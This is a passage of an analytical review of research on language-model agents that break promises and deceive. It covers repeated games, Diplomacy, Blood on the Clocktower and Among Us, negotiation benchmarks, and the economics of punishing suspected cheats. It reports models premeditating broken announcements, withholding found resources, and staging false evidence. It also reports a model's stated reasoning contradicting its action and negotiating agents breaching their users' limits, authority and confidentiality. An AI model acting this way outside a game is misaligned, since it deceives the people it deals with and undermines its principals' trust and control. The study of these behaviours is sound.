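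The researchers read the gap between 72.9% and 38.4% as a sign that most models are less willing to profit at the group's expense, but the results for individual games suggest otherwise. In the public goods game and a game about splitting a restaurant bill, only selfish deviations increase a player's payoff, and GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini took every opportunity to make one. Their average selfish rate is 54% because it includes other games, such as one about joint effort, where a selfish deviation was possible but a win-win one gave a higher payoff.

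### Promises that the models did not choose

The experimenters made up the models' promises. They told a model, for example, that it had publicly announced a catch of 2 fish, and asked how many it would catch. They also told it to maximise its payout. They tried every possible announcement equally often, so that each model faced the same opportunities.

This design makes a high rate of broken announcements almost inevitable. Suppose a player looks only at what the others announced and picks its best action. Its choice will match its own assigned announcement half of the time in a game with two actions and one time in six in a game with six, so it will break 50% of its announcements in the first kind of game and 83.3% in the second. There are three games of each kind, which makes the average 66.7%. A player choosing at random would have the same average. GPT-5-mini broke exactly 66.7%, whether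 the group had three, four or five players.

The overall rate of broken promises, 56.6%, is ten points lower than one would expect from players that ignored their announcements, so the announcements seem to have influenced at least some models. Qwen3-30B had the lowest rate, 29.4%, but that may be because it was bad at spotting better actions, not because it was the most principled. In the joint effort game, it passed up nearly every chance to help itself without hurting anyone.

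Shi and colleagues argue that a model willing to break an assigned promise would probably break its own too. But a model that chooses its own promise can pick one it wants to keep. Shi acknowledges in the thesis that models might treat their own promises differently.

The explanations also suggest that many models paid little attention to what they had supposedly announced. GPT-5.1 rated the reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements. By the published counts, half of these explanations did not mention the announcement, and another 4% mentioned it without acknowledging any change. The researchers conclude that most promise-breaking happens without the model expressing any awareness of it, but the majority is narrow, and the share falls to 42% without two small models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano.

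### Breaking a promise in self-defence

A player may also break its word because it expects others to break theirs. In the joint effort game, each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5, and its payoff is three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice its own. If all five players announce 5 and keep their word, each gets 5. But if one of them drops to 0, each player that kept its word loses 10, while a player that chooses 0 gets 0 whatever the others do.

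Let *p* be the probability that all four other players keep their word, and suppose that any player who breaks its word drops to 0. Keeping the promise is worth 5*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 15*p* − 10, which is positive only if *p* is greater than two thirds. If each of the others independently has a 90% chance of keeping its word, the chance that all four do is 66%, so a cautious player should drop to 0. The researchers would classify this choice as sabotage, because they assume that all the other players keep their word.

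But self-defence probably explains few of the broken announcements in this game. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash deviated as often as a player that ignored its own announcement would, but never in a way that would have lowered the group's minimum. They appear to have relied on the other players' announcements while disregarding their own. The task's wording may have contributed. In one explanation from the fishing game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the others had "already caught" fish they had only announced they would catch.

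In another fishing scenario, Claude did give a defensive reason. It had said it would catch 2 fish, and the others had announced a total of 7, which together would have exactly reached the limit. Claude caught none, explaining that it couldn't trust the 7 to be final. If the others kept their word, Claude gave up 2 fish and helped nobody, so its choice counts as sabotage even though it was trying to protect the lake.

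### Writing down the plan first

In *When Agents Lie*, which appeared in July 2026, Shi and colleagues let the models make their own announcements. They used the same six games. In each of the ten rounds, the agents go through three stages:

1. Each agent privately writes down what it plans to do, what it will announce and how it will react to the others.
2. The agents make their announcements in turn, so later speakers hear the earlier ones.
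3. Each agent sees all the announcements and privately chooses its action.

The plan comes before the announcement, so researchers can use it to tell a premeditated breach from a change of mind. The restaurant game, where players order a cheap or an expensive dish, has four main patterns.

| Plan | Announcement | Order | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive | Expensive | Expensive | Honest |
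| Expensive | Cheap | Expensive | Premeditated breach |
| Cheap | Cheap | Expensive | Impulsive breach |
| Expensive | Cheap | Cheap | Planned to mislead, but kept its word |

The *premeditation rate* is the share of broken announcements that already differed from the agent's plan when it made them. It can count some sincere changes of mind as premeditated. An agent might plan to order the expensive dish, hear three others announce the cheap one, sincerely announce the cheap one too, and then order the expensive dish after all. Since the agents also write down what they intend to announce, researchers could exclude such cases by counting only the false announcements that the agent had planned to make.

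Each model played each game in groups of five copies, making 1,000 decisions per game. The table gives the share of announcements the models broke and, in brackets, the share of those breaches that were premeditated, calculated from the published results.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant bill | 97% (nearly all) | 27% (98%) | 98% (nearly all) |
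| Crowded bar | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (all) |
| Fishing | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
| Volunteering | 29% (4%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
| Public goods | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
| Joint effort | 15% (76%) | 0% | 25% (75%) |

Across all 18 combinations, about 79% of the breaches were premeditated. The rate was above 90% in the combinations where agents broke the most announcements, but not in every game. Shi and colleagues report in their conference abstract that the rate was at least 96% for both GPT-5.2 and Llama in the restaurant and bar games. That is wrong for GPT-5.2 in the bar game, where only about a third of breaches were premeditated.

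In the joint effort game, all five copies of Claude announced the maximum effort and gave it, which is the best possible result for everyone. This perfect record is less impressive than it sounds, because no copy could have gained by breaking its word while the others kept theirs.

Agents can also break their announcements often without betraying each other. In the restaurant game, GPT-5.2 usually announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, while Llama announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one. As a result, each Llama copy averaged 2.99 points per round and each GPT-5.2 copy averaged 2.00. The Llama copies still gave each other trust ratings close to the minimum, because they could see that nobody was ordering what they had announced.

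### When different models play together

The researchers also put one or two agents running one model into a group running another. In the restaurant game, the expensive dish is worth 10 points and costs 8, while the cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. When five players split the bill, a player who orders the expensive dish instead of the cheap one gets 5 more points of enjoyment and pays only 1.2 more, a gain of 3.8 whatever the others order.

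One Llama among four copies of Claude averaged 0.02 points per round, compared with 2.62 for each Claude. Among four copies of GPT-5.2, Llama averaged 0.82 and the GPT-5.2 copies averaged 2.37. Llama did even worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else. Shi and colleagues conclude that Llama treats announcements as commitments, while the other two models treat them as cheap talk. On this account, Llama orders the cheap dish because the others say they will order it too, and the others then order the expensive one.

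Their figures don't support this explanation well, because Llama lost more with the Claude copies, which mostly told it the truth, than with the GPT-5.2 copies. If the other four players always order the expensive dish, Llama gets 2 points for joining them and −1.8 for ordering the cheap one. Its average scores then imply that it ordered the cheap dish in about half of the rounds with Claude and a third of the rounds with GPT-5.2. These proportions also give the right payoffs for the other players. The Claude copies broke only 14% of their announcements, so they must usually have said that they would order the expensive dish, while the GPT-5.2 copies broke 79% of theirs.

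When Llama played only with copies of itself, it also ordered the cheap dish nearly every time, although the others had announced the expensive one. It may simply favour the cheap dish. Researchers could test this by assigning the other players' announcements, as in the April study, and checking whether Llama's orders change with them. In the published table, two Llama copies playing with three copies of GPT-5.2 did better than them, with 4.38 points against 1.53, and the paper doesn't explain why.

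The bar game gives a clearer example of a model profiting from other players' announcements by not believing them. A player who goes to the bar scores 10 points if fewer than half of the players go and −5 otherwise, while a player who stays at home scores 0. Copies of Llama nearly always announced that they would go and then stayed at home. One Claude playing among four Llama copies averaged 7.40 points if it announced first and 8.55 if it announced last, while each Llama averaged 0.04. Claude had apparently learned to ignore what the others said, and it was often the only player at the bar. The Llama copies lost no points as a result. The gap between Claude's average and theirs is far larger than the 0.40 that the paper's text gives as the upper limit for this game.

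Trust ratings did not indicate who was losing. When Llama played the restaurant game with Claude, its average trust in Claude rose from 2.08 in the early rounds to 3.27 in the later ones, although it kept earning less. Shi correctly concludes that such ratings are a poor measure of cooperation. Llama's ratings were still defensible, because the top of the scale was for players who reliably follow through on what they say, and Claude did so most of the time.

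### Does asking for a plan create one?

Models in the April study seldom wrote about deceiving anyone, while those in the July study usually planned their breaches. In the thesis, Shi suggests that this is because agents that choose their own announcements have to think about how these relate to their actions, and because a planning stage gives them a place to plan deception. The two studies also used different models, so one can't tell how much either change contributed.

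Shi, Zhang and colleagues removed the announcement stage in a third study, *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*. They put four copies of GPT-5.4 in charge of a settlement that uses up food and water every round. The agents explore four surrounding regions, and each sees only what happens in the region it is in. Every round, each agent writes a private plan, sends public messages and optional private ones, reads the others' messages, and then acts. The prompts contain no payoff table and don't mention deception, honesty or strategy.

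Each agent has a one-sentence private goal. In some runs, everyone's goal fits the survival of the settlement. In others, the goals compete, and in the rest, some fit and some compete. The researchers ran each version 50 times. A program compared what the agents said with a log of what they had seen, and a language model judged whether the agents had planned any deception.

| | Goals that fit the settlement's survival | Competing goals |
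|---|---|---|
| Deceptive messages | 28.65% | 21.65% |
| Rounds with premeditated deception | 4.75% | 24.65% |
| Rounds with impulsive deception | 20.10% | 6.15% |

With mixed goals, 19.31% of messages were deceptive. Surprisingly, agents with a shared goal sent deceptive messages most often. Some of these may not have been lies, because the program checks whether a claim matches the agent's log, not whether the agent believed it. A cooperative agent that misremembers where it found water would look deceptive. As supplies ran down, invented claims became two to seven times as common, which Shi attributes to pressure rather than to anything the agents stood to gain.

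The ranking also depends on whether one counts deceptive messages or rounds in which agents deceived others. If the two kinds of round in the table don't overlap, agents with competing goals deceived others in about 31% of rounds and agents with shared goals in about 25%. The competitive agents sent fewer deceptive messages partly because they withdrew from the conversation and hoarded supplies.

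Most planned deception took the form of silence. In 61% to 93% of the premeditated rounds, depending on the goals, the agent sent no deceptive message. For example, it might find food and plan not to tell anyone. Shi and colleagues conclude that planned deception shifts from false commitments to withholding information when agents can stay silent. Comparing promises with actions would miss this kind of deception, because an agent that says nothing has made no promise.

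Among agents with competing goals, about 80% of deceptive rounds were premeditated, almost the same as the 79% of breaches in the repeated games. Only agents with shared goals deceived mostly on impulse. The study therefore doesn't show that the earlier protocol created the premeditation. Goals seem to matter more than the announcement stage, although the two studies measure premeditation differently. All the agents still had to write a private plan, so the experiment can't show whether they would have planned any deception without one.

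### Is a written plan an intention?

A plan written before a promise is better evidence of intent than an explanation given later, because it can't be an excuse made up afterwards. But the instructions in *When Agents Lie* may have encouraged deceptive plans. The agent had to state separately what it would do and what it would say, which suggests that the two might differ. It also saw its plan again before making its announcement and before acting, so it may have broken its promise partly because it had just read that it was going to.

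The agents' plans predicted their behaviour much better in some games than in others. For the games with two actions, the published results can be used to calculate how often the agents did what they had planned. All three models followed their plans more than 99% of the time in the restaurant game, but in the volunteering game GPT-5.2 did so only 54% of the time and Claude 64%. Those plans may still have been sincere. Everyone loses 5 points if nobody volunteers, but a player gains a point by leaving it to somebody else, so it makes sense to hear what the others announce before deciding.

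A model's written reasoning can also contradict its actions. In one example from the April study, Qwen3-30B was assigned an announcement that it would catch 0 fish. It wrote that catching more would violate its promise and concluded that "0 is optimal", but its recorded catch was 5. Either the model's reasoning did not guide its choice, or the software recorded its answer incorrectly.

Shi and colleagues call their measure self-reported premeditation for this reason, and they warn that a plan may not reflect the process that produces the action. Cicero's intents are easier to interpret because its language model wrote messages based on them. To test whether written plans similarly guide an agent's actions, researchers could run the same games without a planning stage, or hide the plan from the agent after it wrote it. They could also replace a deceptive plan with an honest one and see whether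 the agent then kept its word, which would mean the plan was guiding its actions. If the agent deceived the other players anyway, the plan was at most a prediction of what it would do.

### Promises between language models in Diplomacy

A player in these small games has at most six actions to choose from, but in Diplomacy, language models negotiate freely and can promise almost anything. Duffy and colleagues (AAAI-26) tracked the promises of four models from 2025, each playing France in eight games. The players had three rounds of negotiation before each set of moves, and the games ended by the in-game year 1925.

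One copy of GPT-4o identified the promises in France's messages and sorted them into four types. If it found several possible promises, the researchers kept the one it was most confident about. Another copy then checked whether France's next orders fulfilled the promise. This table gives the share of each type that France broke.

| Model | Defence (such as non-aggression pacts) | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support |
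|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Overall, Gemini broke the smallest share of its promises, 35.2%, and Kimi-K2 the largest, 51.2%. The difference isn't mainly due to the kinds of promises they made. Nearly half of Kimi-K2's promises were about joint attacks, a kind all the models often broke, but with Gemini's mix of promises Kimi-K2 would still have broken about 48%.

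These rates are far higher than the ones Wongkamjan and colleagues found for people and Cicero, but the two can't be compared directly because theirs are shares of all messages, most of which contain no promise.

All four models broke promises of support and joint attack much more often than promises of defence or neutrality. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models had some understanding of strategic drawbacks and broke the promises that would most have limited their freedom. A simpler explanation is that promises of neutrality are easier to keep. If France orders all its units to hold, it keeps every promise of neutrality but breaks every promise of support. Under the researchers' original prompt, Mistral-Small ordered its units to hold more often than not. The models may also have broken some sincere promises of support by issuing invalid orders.

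The judges add some uncertainty. On a sample of 50 messages, they agreed 84% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after accounting for chance. All of them were versions of GPT-4o with different settings, so they could have made the same mistakes. The researchers don't report checking the results against human judgments.

The betrayal rates also don't show how many of these breaches the models planned, because the published analysis compares only the messages and the orders. Researchers could look for promises that contradicted what a model had just written in its private diary.

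## What changes when players cannot see who broke an agreement?

A private diary may show researchers what a language model planned, but the other players have to judge it by its moves. In Diplomacy they see every move once the turn is over, so the sanctioning agents in the 2022 DeepMind study always know which partner has broken an agreement. Bachrach and Kramár list combining communication with imperfect information as an open question.

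In many other settings, players see only the outcome. If a promised delivery doesn't arrive, the partner may never have sent it, a storm may have sunk it, or a third player may have stolen it.

### Breach, bad luck or a third player

Suppose player B has promised player A a delivery, and A sees only whether it arrives. One partner in ten is a cheat. Deliveries from cheats fail 80% of the time, and deliveries from honest partners fail 10% of the time. Among 1,000 partners, the results would be as follows.

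| | Delivery fails | Delivery arrives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Honest partners | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

After one failure, the probability that B is a cheat is 0.08/0.17, or about 47%. Cheats fail eight times as often as honest partners, but there are nine times as many honest partners, so slightly more than half of all failures come from honest partners.

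A second failure would raise the probability to 88%, while a successful delivery would lower it to 16%. Both figures depend on each delivery being independent of the last. If a third player is robbing all of B's ships, a second failure adds little evidence about B beyond the first.

A 47% chance that England cheated justifies caution, but hardly revenge. In the earlier Brest example, France needed to be 58% sure it could trust England before leaving Brest empty. At 53%, France should guard Brest, and it loses little by doing this if England is honest. If France instead ended all cooperation with England, it would be punishing an honest partner more often than not.

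The 10% in this calculation is a forecast of what would have happened if B had kept its word. In a blind variant of Diplomacy, players can't read one another's orders, so they need such a forecast even after the moves. Suppose England promises support from Belgium for France's attack on Burgundy, and France learns only that the attack failed. Even if England kept its promise, the attack could have failed because Germany cut the support or reinforced its own army in Burgundy.

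France can estimate how likely the attack was to fail, with and without England's support, using the same kind of simulation it uses to choose its moves. It first sets England's order to the promised support, draws the other players' orders from their policies, and counts how often the attack fails. It then repeats the simulations without the English support to find the failure rate if England cheated. In a blind game, France also has to guess where the German units are, so it should vary their positions between simulations.

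The result depends heavily on the forecast. In this table, one partner in ten is still a cheat, and an attack without English support still fails 80% of the time.

| Forecast chance that the attack fails if England is honest | Chance that England cheated, after one failure |
|---|---|
| 2% | 82% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 40% | 18% |

The more likely Germany was to interfere, the weaker the failure is as evidence against England. If France put that chance at 10% when it was really 40%, it would suspect England far too much. Kramár and colleagues' agents could easily make this mistake, because their simulations leave out private deals between other players. If Germany and Italy had secretly agreed to defend Burgundy, France would blame England for the failure, and Germany would have divided its enemies as well as saved Burgundy.

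### What a false alarm costs

The defensive agents in the 2022 study never forgive a betrayal, which works only because they never accuse anyone wrongly. Suppose an honest pair faces a 2% chance each turn that one partner mistakes an accident for a betrayal, and one such mistake ends their cooperation for good. The chance that they still cooperate after 40 turns is 0.98^40, or 45%. After 100 turns, about the length of the games in which the Learned Deviator broke its word, it is 13%. A player with six such partners would on average have fallen out with more than three of them by turn 40, although all six had kept their promises.

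Retaliation makes these mistakes worse. In the earlier example, a sanctioning agent's attack lowered its own and its betrayer's chances of winning by a combined 0.18. If the supposed betrayer was honest, the two partners take this loss without punishing any betrayal.

### Shorter punishments and stronger evidence

Economists have studied this problem in cartels. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that agree to limit production to keep prices high. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others produce, so a fall in the price could mean that somebody is cheating or that demand is weak. If the price falls low enough, the firms produce freely for a fixed period and then return to the agreement.

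In this model, no firm ever cheats. The firms know that weak demand causes every price war, but they still have to go through with it, because firms would start to cheat if they expected no price war.

A simple calculation shows the benefits and drawbacks of a time limit. Suppose each partner earns one point per turn of cooperation and none per turn of punishment. An honest pair sets off a false alarm on 2% of turns, and cheating for one turn raises the chance of an alarm to 52%.

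| Length of punishment | Share of turns on which an honest pair cooperates, in the long run | Largest gain from cheating once that it deters |
|---|---|---|
| 3 turns | 94% | 1.4 points |
| 7 turns | 88% | 3.1 points |
| 20 turns | 71% | 7.1 points |
| Permanent | None | 25 points |

With a punishment of seven turns, honest partners cooperate for 50 turns on average, lose seven to a false alarm and start again. If cheating gains a player no more than three points, a longer punishment only makes honest partners lose more turns to each false alarm. If cheating gains a player enough, the punishment has to be long, and honest partners lose those extra turns too.

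The trigger for punishment also matters. Suppose A and B instead raised an alarm after every failed delivery, which would happen on 10% of honest turns and 80% of dishonest ones. They would catch a cheat sooner, but deterring a gain of three points would take eight turns of punishment, and an honest pair would cooperate on only 56% of turns. The earlier, stricter rule does better because its alarms are much more likely to mean cheating.

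Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti developed this point in 1986. Pearce later explained, in a passage quoted in the blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), that punishing a wider range of outcomes more mildly is generally less efficient, because the wider range is worse at separating good behaviour from bad. In the best arrangement, players either carry on as if nothing had happened or switch to the worst outcome they can sustain.

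People may not forgive as readily as the firms in Green and Porter's model. *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion*, a laboratory test of the theory, found that permanent price wars described its results better than temporary ones. It also found that information about demand did not improve collusion and may sometimes have reduced it. This counts against the idea that better forecasts help by giving firms less reason to suspect their partners when they know demand is weak. One possible explanation is that firms can also use the information to work out when cheating would be most profitable.

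### Waiting for proof

In *Test-then-Punish*, Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026) keep the punishment permanent but delay it until the evidence is strong. They consider agreements to choose moves at random with set probabilities. For example, B might promise A to patrol a northern and a southern strait equally often, in an order that pirates can't predict. No single patrol can break this agreement, so A has to judge B by the pattern over many patrols. The researchers compare this with anti-doping tests that check whether changes in an athlete's biological measurements over time fit natural variation.

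In one of their methods, A keeps a running score for B that starts at 1. After each turn, A multiplies the score by

(B's estimated frequency of the move it just made) / (the agreed frequency of that move).

The estimate comes from B's earlier moves. With two possible moves, it is (the number of times B has made that move before + 1) / (the number of earlier turns + 2). The score tends to stay low if B keeps the agreement and to grow if it doesn't. A starts punishing when the score reaches N/γ, where N is the number of players and γ is the highest acceptable probability of ever punishing an honest player.

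With two players and γ = 5%, the threshold is 40. If B always patrols the north, its score after n turns is 2^n/(n + 1), which is 28 after eight turns and 51 after nine, so A catches B on the ninth turn. The chance that an honest pair ever stops cooperating is at most 5%, however long the game lasts. Under the earlier rule, with a 2% chance of a false alarm every turn, 55% of honest pairs had stopped cooperating by turn 40.

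More players create more chances of a false alarm, so the threshold rises. With seven players, the threshold is 140, and B could patrol the north 11 times before being caught.

### What a careful cheat can still do

If B cheats slightly, patrolling the north 60% of the time instead of 50%, A would need roughly 300 turns to catch it, about three times the length of a long Diplomacy game. Capitaine and colleagues accept this because small deviations bring small gains. In their model, where payoffs run from 0 to 1, a player that shifts 10% of its probability to other moves can gain at most 0.1 per turn on average, though such gains could still decide a close game.

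A cheat with a good record also takes longer to catch. Suppose B divides its first 50 patrols equally and then goes north every time. The honest patrols count in B's favour, so A needs 30 more turns to catch it, rather than the nine it would need without them. The researchers' guarantee that A will catch a cheat reasonably quickly covers only players who deviate in the same way from the start, so it would not cover a player like the Learned Deviator, which keeps its word for the first 80 or 90 turns.

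Their second method divides the game into blocks of equal length and judges each block separately, so B's old record no longer protects it. But every block brings a new risk of a false alarm, and over a long game these risks add up without any fixed limit. B can also reorder its moves within a block, taking the most profitable ones first and using later moves to bring the block's totals back in line.

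In the paper, players face the same game every turn, so rearranging moves helps only because they prefer early gains. It could help much more in a game where the position changes. For example, B could divide its patrols equally and still leave the south unguarded on the turn when A's treasure ship sails through. Both methods test for habits, but a betrayal in Diplomacy may take only one move.

Many recent experiments with AI systems avoid uncertain evidence. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) studies people and AI systems in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and deliberately lets both sides see all previous moves. In the gossip experiments by Zhu and colleagues, most players depend on reports that may be false, but the player who writes a report has seen exactly what the other player did. Players in both studies don't have to work out whether a bad result was an accident.

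### Games in which players hide their side

Games with hidden roles require players to draw conclusions from ambiguous evidence. In Blood on the Clocktower, the evil players know who their teammates are, while the good players don't know who is on which side. Every night the Demon, who leads the evil team, kills somebody, and every day the players vote on whom to execute. The good team wins if it executes the Demon in time.

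*The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) describes Clocktower Bench, a benchmark built on this game. Patel ran 386 games, each with copies of one model as the good team and copies of another as the evil team. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, came first. It scored about 430 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, on the Elo scale used to rank chess players. With that gap, Astra should win about 92% of games between the two.

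This rating combines skill at deceiving with skill at catching deceivers. Clocktower Radio, another benchmark based on the same game, reports results for each side separately. According to Clocktower Radio's *How It Works*, each match consists of two games, and the models swap teams for the second. Kimi K2.6 won 76% of its games as good and 74% as evil, while MiMo-V2.5-Pro won 88% as good and 58% as evil. Their overall ratings were almost the same, 1747 and 1743, so a single rating can hide a difference between the two skills. However, the models had played only 34 and 26 matches, so part of the difference may be chance.

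One of Patel's examples shows how a deceiver can manufacture evidence. Astra played the evil team against Claude Opus 5.5. Its Demon claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that receives information about who might be evil. One of the Demon's teammates, whose power worked even after death, suggested that the Demon accuse him. The good players executed the teammate, and one of them used a power to confirm that he had been evil. They concluded that the Demon was honest, and the evil team won.

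The accusation was true, but it was poor evidence that the accuser was honest. A true accusation suggests that the accuser is good only if an evil player would have been less likely to make it than a good player, and this evil player lost little by sacrificing a teammate. The good players needed to predict how a clever deceiver would behave, just as A needs to know the failure rate for cheats (80%) as well as the rate for honest partners (10%).

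In another game, Opus 5.5 played the evil team against Opus 4.6. The good players had correctly identified the Demon. One of them had truthfully claimed to be the Saint, a good player whose execution makes the evil team win at once. An evil player who would secretly become the new Demon if the old one died supported executing the Demon, on the condition that the players execute the supposed Saint next if the game continued. The Saint called this a fair deal.

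That was an explicit agreement, but the evil player wanted everyone to keep it. She deceived the others about what would follow if the game continued, and her private reasoning shows that she understood this before she made the proposal. Patel chose these games because they impressed him, so they show what the models can do at their best, but not how often they do it.

Llama 3.2, an older model, deceived others much less skilfully. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 text-based games of Among Us, each with four to eight copies of the model. A few players are impostors, who try to kill the crewmates without being caught. The crewmates win by finishing their tasks or by voting out every impostor. When somebody finds a body or calls a meeting, players have three rounds to discuss their suspicions before they vote.

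The impostors won substantially more often than the crew, but their deception doesn't seem to be the reason. Another language model, Gemini, classified 91.2% of the deceptive statements as vague or evasive, 2.2% as false and 0.7% as leaving out important facts; the rest were unclassified. None of these kinds of deception predicted which side would win. Evasive statements were also the most common kind among crewmates, who have no role to hide, so some of what Gemini labelled as deception may have been ordinary vagueness.

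The crew won more often in games where the players voted out more people, but how much they talked made almost no difference. Voting out every impostor is one of the crew's two ways to win, so the first result follows partly from the rules and doesn't show how well the crewmates could tell who was lying. Milkowski and Weninger also cite earlier studies in which reasoning models were better at deceiving than at detecting deception.

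Neither game shows whether players can recognise a broken agreement. An impostor is hostile because the game assigned it that role, and it doesn't need to promise anything first. In the published figures for Among Us, promises made up at most about 0.2% of what either side said. The researchers had expected few, since promises aren't binding in the game. Players also learn whether the person they voted out was an impostor, whereas a trader whose delivery never arrived might not find out what happened to it.

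### Agreements with private information

Apparently nobody has yet tested whether language models can tell a partner's broken agreement from bad luck or a third player's interference. Promises are easy to check in the one-round games that Shi and colleagues used, but those games involve no chance. Several negotiation games from 2026 include private information and have some of what such a test would need.

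In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), a buyer and a seller each have a secret limit on the price they can accept. They exchange messages and formal price offers, so any deal is explicit. The researchers measure whether agents respect their own limits, how much they gain and whether pairs find the deals available to them, but not whether either side later delivers what it promised.

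*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) measures breaches of an agent's duty to the user it represents, rather than breaches of agreements between players. The user sets a private limit, keeps some facts confidential and requires approval for certain deals. The language models reached 13,755 agreements, and 48% of these involved at least one breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality. The rate ranged from 18% for Gemma-4-26B-A4B to 96% for the much smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B. When the user tightened the limit during a negotiation, 13% of later agreements met the old limit but not the new one.

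The researchers can identify these breaches because they know the user's instructions and can read every message. A user who saw only the final price would face the same problem as A with its missing delivery, because a bad price might mean either that the agent had revealed the user's limit or that the other side had bargained well.

*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) studies broken agreements between negotiators. It labels each round in which an agent abandons an agreement, and separately labels when an agent volunteers information about its own project. An outside judge with a full transcript can apply these labels, but a negotiating partner may know less.

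*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) comes closest to the problem of the missing delivery. In its game, an agent can obtain information that another agent needs, but must bear the cost itself. The researchers separately record whether the agent obtained the information, whether it passed it on, whether the other agent used it and how well the team did, so they can see which step went wrong when the team fails. A teammate who saw only the failure would have to estimate how often the team fails even when everyone makes the effort.
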